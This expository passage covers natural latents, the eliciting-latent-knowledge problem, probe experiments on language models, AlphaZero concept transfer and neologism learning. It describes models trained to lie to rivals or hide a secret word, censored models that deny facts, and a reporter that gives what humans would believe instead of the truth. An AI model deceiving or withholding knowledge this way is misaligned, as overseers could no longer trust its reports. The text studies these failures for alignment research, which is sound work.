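The guarantee is that Alice can recover her latent from Bob's, but not necessarily the reverse, because Bob's may contain much more. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only by a relabelling, such as the one between temperature and the speed of sound.

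The guarantee requires little, since Bob can use X1, a list of the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one chunk. Someone could calculate the temperature from this list, but Bob may never do so and may have no concept that resembles temperature. The theorem also does not limit how complicated the calculation can be. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect better of real systems. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that can use only a limited amount of information to make its predictions will tend to keep the latent and drop the rest. This is plausible, but they do not prove it.

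### A coin with an unknown bias

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors ruined it. Suppose that a variable M satisfies mediation except for em bits of information that the parts still share once someone knows M. Suppose also that a variable R is nearly redundant, with an uncertainty of e1 bits for someone who knows only X1 and e2 bits for someone who knows only X2. Then

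H(R | M) ≤ em + e1 + e2.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Let M be the bias and R the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so em is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so e1 is also zero. The second batch usually has the same median as the first, but Wentworth and Lorell calculate an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives almost the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and in that range the uncertainty is about 1 bit.

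Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias is even lower, about 0.04 bits, because the exact bias predicts the median better than another thousand flips would.

An agent that thinks in terms of biases can therefore almost always work out Carol's median. But the median isn't enough to work out the bias, because it shows only whether the bias is above or below one half. The median is nearly redundant but does not satisfy mediation, so it is not a natural latent. The bias is much closer to being one, because either batch gives a good estimate of it.

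### Agreeing on the parts

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way. Suppose Bob instead takes the positions of the molecules as one part and their velocities as the other. He can't calculate the temperature of an ideal gas in a fixed container from the positions, so the temperature is no longer redundant. The positions and velocities are unrelated, so Bob needs no latent at all. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time. This is a sensible default, because things mostly affect what is near them, but it is an extra assumption about how both agents see the world.

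Even when two agents agree on how to divide something into parts, the division can be unhelpful. For example, treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 parts gives a poor bound because the errors add up, and treating them as two parts of 500 rolls gives a much better one.

The division also determines which concepts count as natural. For example, two generators could use different variables to produce the earlier pictures of discs that differ in width and brightness. If the two parts are photographs of the same disc under the same lamp, they share both width and brightness. The pair (width, brightness) is a natural latent, but so is the rotated pair, in which each variable mixes the two. The theorem implies that each pair is a function of the other, but it gives no reason to prefer width to a mixture. If someone changes the lamp at random between the photographs, the photographs share only the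 width, so width is a natural latent and the mixtures are not. Natural latents can therefore separate the factors that people separate, but only if the observations include parts that share one factor without the other.

### Concepts that may not qualify

For many pairs of variables, no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if each variable alone determines some common quantity and the two are independent given its value. The heights of fathers and sons do not meet this condition. Shared genes and circumstances explain why tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but these cannot be determined from one person's height. Bob could explain the same data by using the father's height as the latent, and Alice could not recover the genes from that.

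Which human concepts pass is an open question. *Tree* is a promising candidate because any one of the bark, a leaf or a slice of the trunk is enough to identify a tree. *Consent* seems harder because a signature on a contract looks much the same whether or not someone threatened the signer, so many parts of the record don't show whether the signer consented. *Harm* has a similar problem, since the same scar could come from an assault or from an operation the patient wanted. One reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* argued more generally that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine, even approximately.

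*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* contrasts the distinction between tulips and sunflowers with the category of things that were polite in Victorian society, which an outsider could not easily learn from a few examples. It adds that a latent is natural only relative to a set of data. If someone painted all the world's tulips blue, red would no longer be part of a good definition of a tulip. Film of Victorian dinners might not reveal the rules of politeness, but if several etiquette manuals gave the same rules, a reader could learn them from any one manual. A model trained on text may therefore have natural latents for social concepts that a model trained on film lacks. However, those latents would concern what people write about politeness or consent. A model that has learned how people write about consent may still be unable to tell whether a particular person gave it.

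### When predictions differ slightly

The result requires Alice's and Bob's predictions to match exactly, which two real agents' predictions never do. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell show that the result can fail when this requirement is relaxed.

Suppose X1 is a random million-bit message that goes into a cable, and X2 is what comes out. Alice is almost certain the cable works and X2 will equal X1, while Bob is almost certain the cable is broken and X2 will be random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The whole message is a natural latent for Alice. A constant is a natural latent for Bob, because he expects X1 and X2 to be almost unrelated. Both latents meet the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

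The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of predictions, is the average evidence we would see for one set over the other if the first were true. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the size of the message. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the message, while Bob's contains none. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a small divergence does not guarantee similar latents.

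Several readers doubted that this was a defect, because Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds and sending one message through the cable would show who is right. Wentworth and Lorell agree that the two sets of predictions are intuitively far apart, and suggest that a different measure of distance might be better. They also propose constructing the latents in a particular way for which they proved a bound, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

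The readers' point is partly persuasive, but it is less reassuring when one agent is a machine that people consult because it knows more than they do. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one reader proposed a way to use such a machine. The person and the machine would start with the same predictions about some future observations, and the machine would then make the observations. The person could work out the quantity of interest from the machine's latents without seeing the observations. This way, an engineer might learn whether a hidden beam had cracked. The reply was that the theorem is not robust when the predictions agree only approximately, and that one would expect trouble with updates of this sort. A version of natural latents based on the lengths of computer programs partly avoids this problem.

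### Whether goals supply the concepts

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis more directly. It argues that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept *blue*. A system with unlimited memory can list what to do in every situation, so it needs no summaries. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that signals flowers 40 metres away, and people had to study bees for years to acquire it.

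To isolate the effect of goals, the post describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white rim around a black square. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory, but the first will probably form the concepts *top half* and *bottom half*, and the second *rim* and *middle*.

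In a reply, Wentworth accepted that the environments must be mostly the same. He denied that the systems need similar goals or constraints, and said that showing that systems with different goals fail to converge would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. He added that the systems must be capable enough and that their goals must reward general ability. People cannot see radio waves or infrared, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. In his view, an environment contains a definite, discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker agents use different subsets of it.

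The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Each round starts from a random grid, so one pixel gives no information about any other, and no latent is needed to explain them. Wentworth's theory therefore does not predict that *top half* is natural. The game does show that an agent's goals can make a concept useful even when the structure of the world does not make it natural. Some human concepts may be like this, such as the earlier example of *weed*, and many legal and moral categories could be too.

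Wentworth's reply is hard to disprove, because if a system lacks some supposedly natural concept, a defender can always say that the system isn't capable or general enough yet. The claim that the set of natural concepts is discrete is easier to test. If it is true, researchers should not find a continuous range of concepts between *tree* and *bush*, with different agents settling at different points along it.

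### What experiments could show

Wentworth planned from the start to test the hypothesis. The 2021 post proposes simulating a realistic system in detail, calculating which information matters at a distance, and checking whether that information is compact and people recognise it. Networks would then be trained on the simulation and examined for the same information. Wentworth hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the natural abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form.

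The 2025 paper contains theorems, the calculation about Carol's coin and some informal examples, but no experiment on a trained network. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell cite how quickly babies learn words, the human-like concepts researchers have found inside networks, and the work of Huh and colleagues. None of this evidence measures mediation or redundancy, and all of it also fits the view that shared concepts come from similar learners and data. A better test would use systems with different goals and sensors in an environment where researchers had already calculated the natural latents.

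Wentworth warned in the forum discussion that anyone trying to apply the theorem directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". One difficulty is that a word does not specify the parts of the world over which its meaning is a natural latent. Even when a translation is sure to exist, Wentworth and Lorell leave to the agents "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents".

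## Why a trained translator may report only what people would believe

Even if every human concept can be calculated from a machine's variables, people still have to find the calculation. The obvious approach is to train a translator on cases where people know the right answer and hope that it also works where they don't. An earlier form of this problem concerned the goals of artificial agents.

### Goals stated in an outdated ontology

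De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent models the world with classical physics, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces this model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. It now predicts more accurately but has no way to tell which states of the new model satisfy its goal, a problem de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*.

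The proposed solution is to translate each state s of the new ontology into a state φ(s) of the old one. If U gives the value of each state in the old ontology, the agent can then value s as U(φ(s)). To find φ, a program looks for maps in both directions between the old and new models. If the program translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the original model gives. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

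In a small test, an agent believed it was in a corridor with four places, and its goal was to stand at the right end. It then learned there were five places. The best of ten attempts to map the new places to the old ones matched each end with the same end and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The agent's goal was therefore still the right end, as most people would expect.

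The test was easy in one respect, because the agent could see when it had reached an end of the corridor. People often care about things they cannot observe directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world. Suppose an AI system learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible futures. If one future includes a genocide in a remote country but hardly any of the pictures show it, people will rank that future about as high as one without a genocide. They will rank it low only if they notice mass graves in a news broadcast. The system may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

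It seems that the system should aim at what people actually value, regardless of what they notice. But some of the things people value may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the system should do. The *pointers problem* is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. A system that uses the person's model may predict badly, but the person's values may not be defined in a better model. Natural latents are a later attempt to identify cases where a correspondence must exist.

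### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a problem about training in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and many security devices too complicated for a person to operate. A network called the *predictor* receives the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program then looks for actions that lead to a video people approve of.

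Some of those actions may produce a good video without protecting the diamond, for example by letting a thief replace it with a perfect fake. To predict the video correctly then, the predictor must somehow represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second network, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is to train a reporter whose answers match what the predictor represents. People can supply the training answers only for simple events that they understand from the video.

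Suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's net has no such variable, but it has one for each point in space, which records what is there. Two very different reporters could then do well in training:

- The *direct translator* goes through the predictor's variables for points in space, finds the diamond, sets the person's variable accordingly and answers from that.
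- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude about the diamond, and gives that as its answer.

Let t(x) be the answer that follows from the predictor's variables in case x, and h(x) the answer a person would give after watching the video. The training labels come from people, so training minimises

Σ error(R(x), h(x)) over the training cases x,

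where R is the reporter. The developers include only cases that people understand, which means that h(x) = t(x) for every x in the training set. The direct translator (R = t) and the human simulator (R = h) therefore both have zero error. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake.

| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
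|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | None in the training set | No | Yes |

People need the reporter most in the last case, but they cannot train on it because nobody could label it from the video. The two reporters are like "green" and "grue", which both apply to every emerald examined so far.

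### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each idea through a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker", who tries to describe a plausible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to defeat a proposal, even if it is unlikely, because the researchers want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become.

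The builder might start by collecting better data, having one person operate the vault, try to deceive another, and then label the result. If the operator tampers with the camera through one of a hundred software flaws, she knows what happened even if the observer has not thought of that flaw. A reporter that imitates the observer would therefore make mistakes in training, but one that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws, would not. This second reporter would still fail later if a plan relied on physics that no person knows.

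Another idea is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. That should make the translator simpler, but only if the definitions are short. Suppose it takes 100 pages to describe how a person draws conclusions from a video. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, ten pages of definitions might be enough. If it represents the world as quantum fields, the definitions have to build up from fields to atoms, molecules and objects, which might take 1,000 pages. The penalty would then favour the simulator, because the description of human reasoning is still only 100 pages long.

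A penalty on computation has a better chance of favoring the direct translator. The human simulator must reconstruct a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. However, a predictor might have 10¹³ variables, and combining even some of them could take longer than simulating a person answering an easy question. Christiano and colleagues think that a training set with sufficiently difficult inferences might give the translator a lasting advantage. Some difficult questions would not help, such as those that depend on breaking a strong code, because neither reporter could answer them.

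The builder could also penalise a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor can represent a theft before it has worked out the whole video, so the translator could answer early, while the simulator would have to wait for the video. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows a diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can settle either what people will believe or whether the diamond is stolen will therefore answer too early and give the wrong answer.

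These counterexamples show that each method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues accept that ordinary training on easy questions might produce the direct translator in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

### Why a different ontology is worse than a lie

Someone who lies about a diamond has the concept of a diamond, but the predictor may have no single variable for "the diamond is in the vault". If it did, the direct translator would only need to read that variable, and a penalty on complexity would probably be enough to favour the direct translator. ARC describes learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's as the core difficulty. This difficulty remains even if nothing in the system is trying to deceive anyone, because the human simulator is just a function that fits the labels.

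Christiano and colleagues describe several ways the ontologies might differ. A predictor might work at a lower level than people do, representing atoms instead of objects. It might also work at a higher level, for example by using principles about how ideas spread to predict the course of a society, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most that it might use a messy mixture of calculations that people would not recognise as concepts.

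Such a mismatch also undermines the attempt to improve the training data. Christiano and colleagues consider having people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the video best, so that they would understand as much as the predictor and could label harder cases. But the best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief". People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond. To label the cases, they would need the translation they were trying to learn. If the diamond's position were a natural latent, a translation would have to exist, but the human simulator would fit the labels just as well.

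A correct translation can also leave out something important. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a machine of that time could tell them apart, and a process in the vault was about to turn a piece of jadeite into nephrite. If the owner asked whether the jade would still be there, the correct answer would be yes, even if only jadeite had the properties that made the stone valuable. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only that the machine avoid clearly wrong answers, such as saying the diamond is still there when it has gone.

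### Whether the training data contain enough information

One objection is that a fully automatic solution would need information missing from its data. Suppose a training method always produced a reporter that never wrongly called a plan safe and that correctly approved at least one safe plan people could not have labelled. People could add the newly approved plans to the training set, train again and repeat. If the method never got stuck, it would eventually apply human concepts correctly in situations no person had ever imagined. But people extend their concepts to new situations based partly on what they want, and the training set contained only plain questions about facts.

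For example, a surgical technique that turned a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule, would leave it looking healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. It is hard to see how a reporter could learn from ordinary examples that this change makes "the dog is healthy" false but leaves "the diamond is in the vault" true, unless it had information about why people care about dogs and diamonds.

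The argument has not led to a proof that ELK is impossible, and it sets a higher standard than a useful solution would have to meet. Much of the argument depends on the guarantee of perfect safety. If each of 100 rounds of training had an independent 1% chance of adding a mistake, the chance of avoiding mistakes in every round would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a realistic method could not extend its own data indefinitely. A reporter could also answer "unclear" in strange cases, although it would have to recognise them. And people can ask about consequences they understand, such as whether the dog will be alive in a month. The objection does show that the labels are not enough without something else, such as an inductive bias, to favour the right extension of a concept.

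A second objection is that a translator might misinterpret the predictor's variables, even if it always reports its interpretation faithfully. Training rewards a translator for agreeing with people, and if the predictor has enough variables, there may be many ways to assign them meanings that make people's answers true. This objection applies Putnam's argument about unintended interpretations to a network. In an extreme case, a reporter could work out what a person would say and then construct an interpretation of the variables that makes it true. Such a reporter would count as a translator but would be no more useful than the human simulator.

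More data and a preference for simple translations would rule out many of these interpretations, since two different things rarely have exactly the same relations to everything else. But they would not reliably rule out an interpretation based on the person's own conclusions, because it agrees with every label. One suggestion is to train the reporter on the work of researchers who study the insides of networks, so that it learns how they find out what a variable represents. Those researchers could also follow each variable from when it first appears in training. This would at least make the predictor's structure count as evidence, but the reporter would copy the researchers' mistakes, and the approach requires an understanding of large networks that they do not yet have.

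### What experiments have recovered

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested parts of the problem on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In one set, the mistake was to add one to the first digit of a sum, so with "Bob" in the prompt a model would accept 21 + 35 = 66.

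Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' internal numbers, using only prompts with "Alice", and tested them on prompts with "Bob". They measured how often a probe gives a true statement a higher score than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful performance. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, reaching about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for untruthful performance and 0.87 for truthful performance.

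Mallen and colleagues note that their training data were ambiguous in much the same way as the data in the diamond example. With "Alice" in the prompt, the correct answer was also the answer the model would give, so a probe could have learned to report either. In the middle layers, most probes learned to report the correct answer. This is good evidence that training does not always produce the harmful solution, although the alternative here was the model's own output, not a person's belief.

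Other models have given the opposite result. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. One set of probes learned only from conversations with allies, where the true number and the answer required by the game are the same. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time, these probes scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, ranking the cases almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the required answer would. Probes that learned from both kinds of conversation, with the true number as the label, scored 1.000, so the true number was still present in the network.

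In the same study, two probes for another model were both right about every test conversation with an ally, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. Success on the easy cases therefore did not show which probe would work on the deceptive ones. The probes that recovered the truth had been trained with correct labels for the deceptive cases, which the owner of the diamond would lack. They also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt stated the secret number, so the probes may have found a stored copy of it rather than something the model had worked out. None of the models Jayabahu tested deceived reliably when they had to infer the number.

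Experiments have recovered knowledge that models do not normally state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could find the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Changing the prompt and training the models on unrelated examples of honesty each brought out many facts that the models usually withheld or denied, but no technique removed all the false answers. The models were also good at identifying their own false answers when asked.

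The hidden knowledge in these cases was already in human terms, because a secret word is an ordinary word and people elsewhere openly discuss the censored facts. The experiments offer encouragement about uncovering concealed knowledge, but they do not test whether anyone can translate a concept that people lack.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the case where people cannot supply good labels. It trains a model on labels the model generates itself. On a task at which the model was better than people, this method reached 80% accuracy, matching training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. The method worked when the relevant concept was already prominent in the model. When the researchers, without telling the model, defined a "better" poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This is expected, since nothing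 in the task pointed to the sun, but it shows that such a method finds the distinction most prominent in the model, which may not be the one people have in mind.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests prompting and probing methods on data that contains another very prominent feature besides the distinction between true and false. All the methods did worse on this data, and combining several predictors only partly helped. In a model trained on human writing, what a person would believe could be such a feature. The paper also warns that without correct labels, a method could fail unnoticed.

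Experimenters avoid this danger by choosing questions whose answers they know. Mallen and colleagues explain that they used harder questions, but not ones that defeat human experts, because otherwise they could not have measured success. In a closer test of the diamond problem, the experimenters would know a concept that the people labelling the data lack, and would train a predictor that relies on it. The experimenters would still have to understand the concept, so the test could not include the messy ontologies that most worry Christiano and colleagues.

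## Teaching people the concepts a machine has found

A translator cannot put a machine's distinction into human terms if people have no concept for it. People would first have to learn the concept from the machine. Chess is a good place to try this because programs play far better than any person, and a learner's moves are some evidence of whether the lessons worked.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

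### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these to explore many continuations and selects the most promising line of play.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that the network represents it as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, which people can't provide for a concept they don't yet know. The researchers therefore compare AlphaZero's chosen line of play with a clearly worse line that its search rejected. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present in the chosen line.

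Let a(t) be the network's internal numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and b(t) the numbers after t moves of the worse one. The method looks for the direction v that solves

minimise |v1| + |v2| + … + |vd|, subject to v · a(t) ≥ v · b(t) for every t up to T.

The product v · a(t) measures how strongly the concept is present. Minimising the sum favours a direction that uses only a few of the d numbers. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Rejected lines that branch off later add further constraints. The problem is *convex*, meaning that any solution no small change can improve is also the best overall, so standard software can find it.

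Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the chosen line exceeds the worse one by (2, −1) after one move and by (2, 1) after two. The direction v = (0.5, 0) gives a difference of 1 both times, and no direction with a smaller sum of absolute values does as well. The concept therefore depends only on the first number. The formula as printed would also allow a v of all zeros, so a working version must require a minimum difference, such as the 1 used here.

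Schut and colleagues searched two layers of AlphaZero's network, each of which represents a position with 16,384 numbers. In both layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in slightly more independent directions than positions from human games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). AlphaZero's games may therefore contain something new, although an extra direction need not be a concept. To concentrate on knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late, the researchers used only positions in which its final version and a somewhat weaker earlier version preferred different moves.

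### Which concepts to teach

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes*, positions in which the same inequalities hold. They chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games to measure how much general training would help. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

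The second filter measured novelty. It rebuilt v as well as possible from k directions typical of human games, then from k directions typical of AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games.

A concept passed only if the difference was positive for every value of k tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. Passing means that a concept's direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and seldom use it.

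*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers chose prototypes to use as puzzles. They checked AlphaZero's estimate of each position against the results of further games, and removed positions whose evaluation changed abruptly along the line or whose solutions were in published tables. A few poor puzzles got through, including a drawn position with many equally good moves, from which a player could learn very little.

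### The test with four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each was given puzzles for three or four concepts to work on at home. They spent two hours solving the first set, one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and two hours solving a new set for the same concepts. Each phase mostly had four puzzles per concept, and nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

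| Player (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but one accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and this mix of rises, ties and falls can't produce an error below about 0.3. A sign test on the eight rises and two falls gives p = 0.11. Schut and colleagues regard the study as a proof of concept and want a larger one.

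A bigger problem is that the study describes no control group for the players, although it compared the student networks with others trained on random positions. Perhaps an hour with any of AlphaZero's games would have helped the players as much. Schut and colleagues concede that the lessons may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players of this strength do so anyway. Student networks that trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, and improved more than those that had trained on random positions. This gives some reason for concern, because good examples can evidently improve play in general.

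The players' comments are more encouraging. In one puzzle, the natural move puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. The player called the bishop move "clever" and improved from zero to two correct answers out of four on this concept. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common.

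### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles partly because any description in words would make a new concept sound like an old one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this difficulty is general. One example is a language model unit that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they would call sentiment. A new word would remind them that the machine's concept only overlaps with theirs.

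Hewitt and colleagues partly accept the objection that a long enough description in ordinary English could replace a new word, but they argue that people can't easily build on a long description. Speakers who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would have trouble forming words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

They also show how to add a word to a language model. The model turns each word into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers add a new word w with its own embedding and freeze everything else. Each training example has a prompt x that contains w, a response y⁺ that fits the concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't. Let r(y) be the logarithm of how many times more probable y has become than it was under the original model. Follow-up work adjusts the embedding to minimise

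−log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β × r(y⁺)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a fixed positive number. The first term rewards favouring the fitting response over the other, and the second rewards making it more probable than before. A prompt without w gets exactly the responses it would have got from the original model.

In their first test, Hewitt and colleagues replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". The language model Gemma never met these limits with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. A second new word stood for diversity. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten guesses spread evenly at random would have a 69% chance. The new word made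 Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Both words carry a human concept into the machine, but a third word took its concept from Gemma itself. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave answers that averaged 3.8 on its own scale, against 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. In the second case, it sometimes refused to give a harmless recipe. The word captured something about Gemma's standard, but the experiment didn't test whether any person had learned that standard.

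Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, came closer to this by asking a small Gemma model what its new words meant and compiling its answers into descriptions. They tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The descriptions closed 83%, so people could often find out in plain English what a word did.

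Some of the model's explanations worked without making sense to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the responses of another model, Gemini. Someone could use "lack" to get shorter answers without knowing why it works. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

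New words may add little when people can already describe what they want. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, against 94.8% for a plain instruction. The word for children's answers closed 69.2%, against 85.7% for an instruction. When a prompt contained both words, the score for suiting children fell to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had better results when they trained words together. Their hardest concept, which people can't easily describe, was an answer that a stronger model would give a higher probability. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave examples instead.

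Work in 2026 has mostly continued to teach machines rather than people. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new words from definitions alone. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for an unwanted trait, includes that word in the prompt while the model learns from other data, then removes it before people use the model.

### Concepts that may be too complex to learn

Some of a machine's concepts may be beyond any person. Nothing in AlphaZero's training favoured ideas that a human player could keep in mind, and Schut and colleagues accept that some of its concepts may be intrinsically hard for people. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to a corner. The move is safe because Black's attack fails, but it takes a long calculation to see this, and the grandmaster found the move worrying. A concept of safety that depends on so much calculation may be no use to someone who can't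 do it. The teachability filter doesn't rule out such concepts, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's account of useful words suggests that useful concepts should be much simpler than the machine's full calculations. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever come up again. To be useful in many situations, a concept has to leave out most of the detail of each, as an engineer's concept of a gear leaves out its atoms.

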